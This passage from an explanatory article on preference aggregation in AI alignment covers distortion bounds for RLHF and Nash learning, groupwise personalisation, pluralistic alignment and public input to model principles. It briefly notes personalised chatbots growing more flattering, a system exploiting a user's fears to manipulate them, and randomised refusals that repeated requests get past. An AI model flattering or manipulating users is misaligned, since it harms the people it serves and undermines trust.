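Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, using 2,048 simulated comparisons between colours for each population. As in their earlier example, the RLHF model gave blue when there were two colours but switched to red when the team added green. A model trained to approximate a maximal lottery gave blue, the majority's favourite, nearly every time in both cases. When majority preferences formed a cycle, the maximal lottery model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model converged on an arbitrary one. The task is simple, so the experiment confirms the theory but shows little about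 advice or refusals. Halpern and colleagues also point out that the protection against copies is limited, because even a very close copy can change a maximal lottery if it isn't exact.

Randomising can also cause problems for shared rules. It may be a fair way to choose between three equally popular colours, but if a chatbot refuses a dangerous request one time in three, a user who is refused can repeat the request until it answers.

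### How much usefulness a rule can lose

In the drug example, the best rule has a mean utility of 7 and refusing has 6, so if a method chooses refusal, the ratio of the best mean utility to the one it achieves is 7/6, or about 1.17. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the highest such ratio over all possible populations, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible mean utility, and 2 means it may achieve only half.

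They assume that each person gives every answer x a value u(x) between 0 and 1 and chooses a over b with probability σ(s · (u(a) − u(b))), where σ is the logistic function. Here s measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. Someone who values a at 1 and b at 0 picks a 73% of the time if s is 1, and 99.3% of the time if s is 5.

Nash learning has a distortion of

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

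which is about 1.08 when s is 1, 2.5 when s is 5, and 5 when s is 10. More reliable choices make the guarantee worse because they reveal less about strength of preference.

The proof puts two straight lines around the curve σ. If a person values one answer d points more than another, the probability of choosing it exceeds one half by at most sd/4, because the curve is steepest at zero. It also exceeds one half by at least (σ(s) − ½) · d, because the curve bends downwards as d grows. For any person, the probability of choosing the Nash policy's answer over the best policy's answer is therefore at most

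½ + (s/4) · u(Nash answer) − (σ(s) − ½) · u(best answer)

The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted policy, including the best one. So, averaged over people, the second term is at least as large as the third. Rearranging limits the ratio of the two mean utilities to s/(4σ(s) − 2), which equals the formula above.

No method can guarantee less distortion if each person makes only one comparison. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population that is evenly split between the two answers in every comparison. With s at 5, for example, 2.5% of people could value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The special answer then has about 2.5 times the mean utility of any other, but no method can identify it from the comparisons.

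RLHF has a weaker guarantee. With no KL penalty, its distortion is at least about s when s is large, roughly twice that of Nash learning, and at most the square of the formula above. A limit on KL divergence can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially in s. This happens in a population where most comparisons involve a popular answer, c, that the reference model almost never gives. A tiny minority loves answer b, and a large majority mildly values answer a. Because of that minority, b does slightly better against c than a does, so the reward model scores b higher. The policy can't move far enough from the reference model to give c often, so it gives b, although a has a far higher mean utility.

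This case arises only when the annotated answers differ greatly from the reference model's own. Oko and colleagues found that RLHF stays close to the best possible result when the two match, so a developer can avoid much of the danger by taking candidate answers from the model it is about to tune. All these bounds concern mean utility, so a method with low distortion may still serve a minority badly.

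### Different answers for known groups

A chatbot that knows something about its users can give different groups different answers. This is simple if every user belongs to only one group, because the developer can run Nash learning separately for each group. But a young coffee expert belongs to at least two groups and receives only one recommendation. Creating a group for every combination of traits would leave very little data in each one.

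*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a method that keeps one distribution over answers for each group. A user's answer comes from a weighted mixture of the distributions for all the groups they belong to, and each new comparison updates those distributions. Every group gets the distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best single policy for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the KL limit allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

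One test of the method used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with one simulated comparison per person for training. Performance in each of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, was measured as the best single policy's mean utility divided by the learned policy's, so lower is better. For the worst-served group, this ratio averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning on the whole population, compared with 1.12 for choosing a coffee at random. Nash learning on the whole population gave higher average satisfaction than random choice, but lower satisfaction for several groups.

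In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing people of different ages and backgrounds. The ratios for the worst-served group were 1.07 and 1.36. Neither test trained a language model. Both concerned private choices, and using the same method for an election would mean telling each group what it prefers to hear.

### Showing views, adopting them or matching them

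Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which one model can reflect many views:

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism** means answering from a requested perspective, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a particular value.
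- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as people in a chosen population would give it.

Showing several views suits contested public questions because the chatbot doesn't have to choose one. The developer still has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count answers with suggestive but inconclusive evidence, and answers that large parts of the population accept. If the developer sets these limits badly, the chatbot may present a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one. Stating how much support each view has could help, though the models of 2024 did this poorly.

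An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, collected views from models trained for different communities and used another model to summarise them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present several views. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that Overton pluralism, where one answer presents several views, is compatible with current training because long answers typically include a few different perspectives.

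Steering suits private choices, such as asking for feedback from a stoic's point of view. The developer still has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a model prompted to answer as a member of some group may produce a stereotype.

Matching a population's answers is useful for simulating a survey, and researchers test it by comparing a model's answers with real survey results. It is a poor rule for advice, as the earlier comparison of laptop recommendations showed, and a model that followed it would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard preference tuning makes models match populations less closely, which fits the earlier finding that tuning magnifies majorities.

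All three approaches depend on whose views count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers state whether they measure success by the judgments of a whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group. An answer might cover every view that Americans consider reasonable and still omit one that is common in India.

### Personalising within fixed limits

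Gârbacea argues that developers should personalise behaviour that mainly affects the user, but keep behaviour the same for everyone when it also affects other people.

| How far to personalise | Examples |
|---|---|
| Freely | Tone, length, format, technical level |
| With safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable users |
| Not at all | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others |

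The safeguards include letting users see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them, and having outside auditors look for discrimination or manipulation. Gârbacea says personalisation helps people with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off. The measured increases in flattery and weaker safety judgments in the previous section suggest that this is too optimistic, at least without effective safeguards.

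The boundary is also hard to draw on public questions. Gârbacea lists emphasis among the things that may vary, but two accurate answers about an election can leave readers with opposite impressions by emphasising different facts. Most of the difficult cases fall into the middle row of the table, where the proposal offers safeguards but no clear rule.

A single default for all users has advantages. Outsiders can test it with one set of prompts, and people who dislike it can all criticise the same behaviour. If every user gets a different chatbot, an auditor must test many combinations of prompts and user profiles, and users may not know that others get different answers. Fixed limits can preserve shared standards on accuracy and safety, as Gârbacea replies, but anything that varies within those limits remains harder to check.

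A shared default also makes targeted manipulation harder. A system that has learned a person's fears and biases could use the argument most likely to persuade them, or gradually shift their preferences in a commercially useful way. Gârbacea acknowledges this danger but argues that a default built on majority preferences also manipulates people, by making them more alike. The two risks differ because a default that has no information about users can't exploit their particular weaknesses.

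Isolation is a slower risk of personalisation. People whose chatbots always satisfy their current tastes may find fewer reasons to change them, and may lose the shared information citizens need to argue productively. Common defaults have a related problem. Gârbacea cites research in which extensive use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. The proposed solution is to personalise answers while guaranteeing some exposure to other views, but somebody has to decide how much exposure is enough and which views to include.

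Defenders of a common default can also say that it already serves hundreds of millions of people well enough. Gârbacea answers that satisfied users have never seen what a personalised system could do for them, and that overall satisfaction hides the people the default serves badly. This is a good argument for personalising laptop advice, but a weaker one for personalising a refusal rule, where an exception for one user may put someone else at risk.

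### Who sets the limits

Gârbacea suggests that open deliberation and procedures for challenging the limits could give them legitimacy, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values. That brings back the problem of combining views. Anthropic's constitutional AI, for example, trains a model to follow written principles. Halpern and colleagues point out that choosing the principles is a way of aggregating preferences, and that somebody must still decide what to do when the principles conflict.

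Anthropic has tried asking the public what principles a chatbot should follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe how about 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on them. The team trained a model on the principles that had support across different groups of voters. It showed less bias on nine social dimensions than a model trained on principles written by the developer, and did equally well on language and mathematics tests. Requiring broad support protects minorities from principles they reject, but it also leaves out the questions on which the public is most divided.

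OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, separates fixed rules from defaults that users and business customers can change. This resembles Gârbacea's proposal. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge answers to contested requests and had compared their views with the document. Their views mostly matched it, and OpenAI changed some of the wording where they did not. OpenAI decided which suggested changes to adopt.
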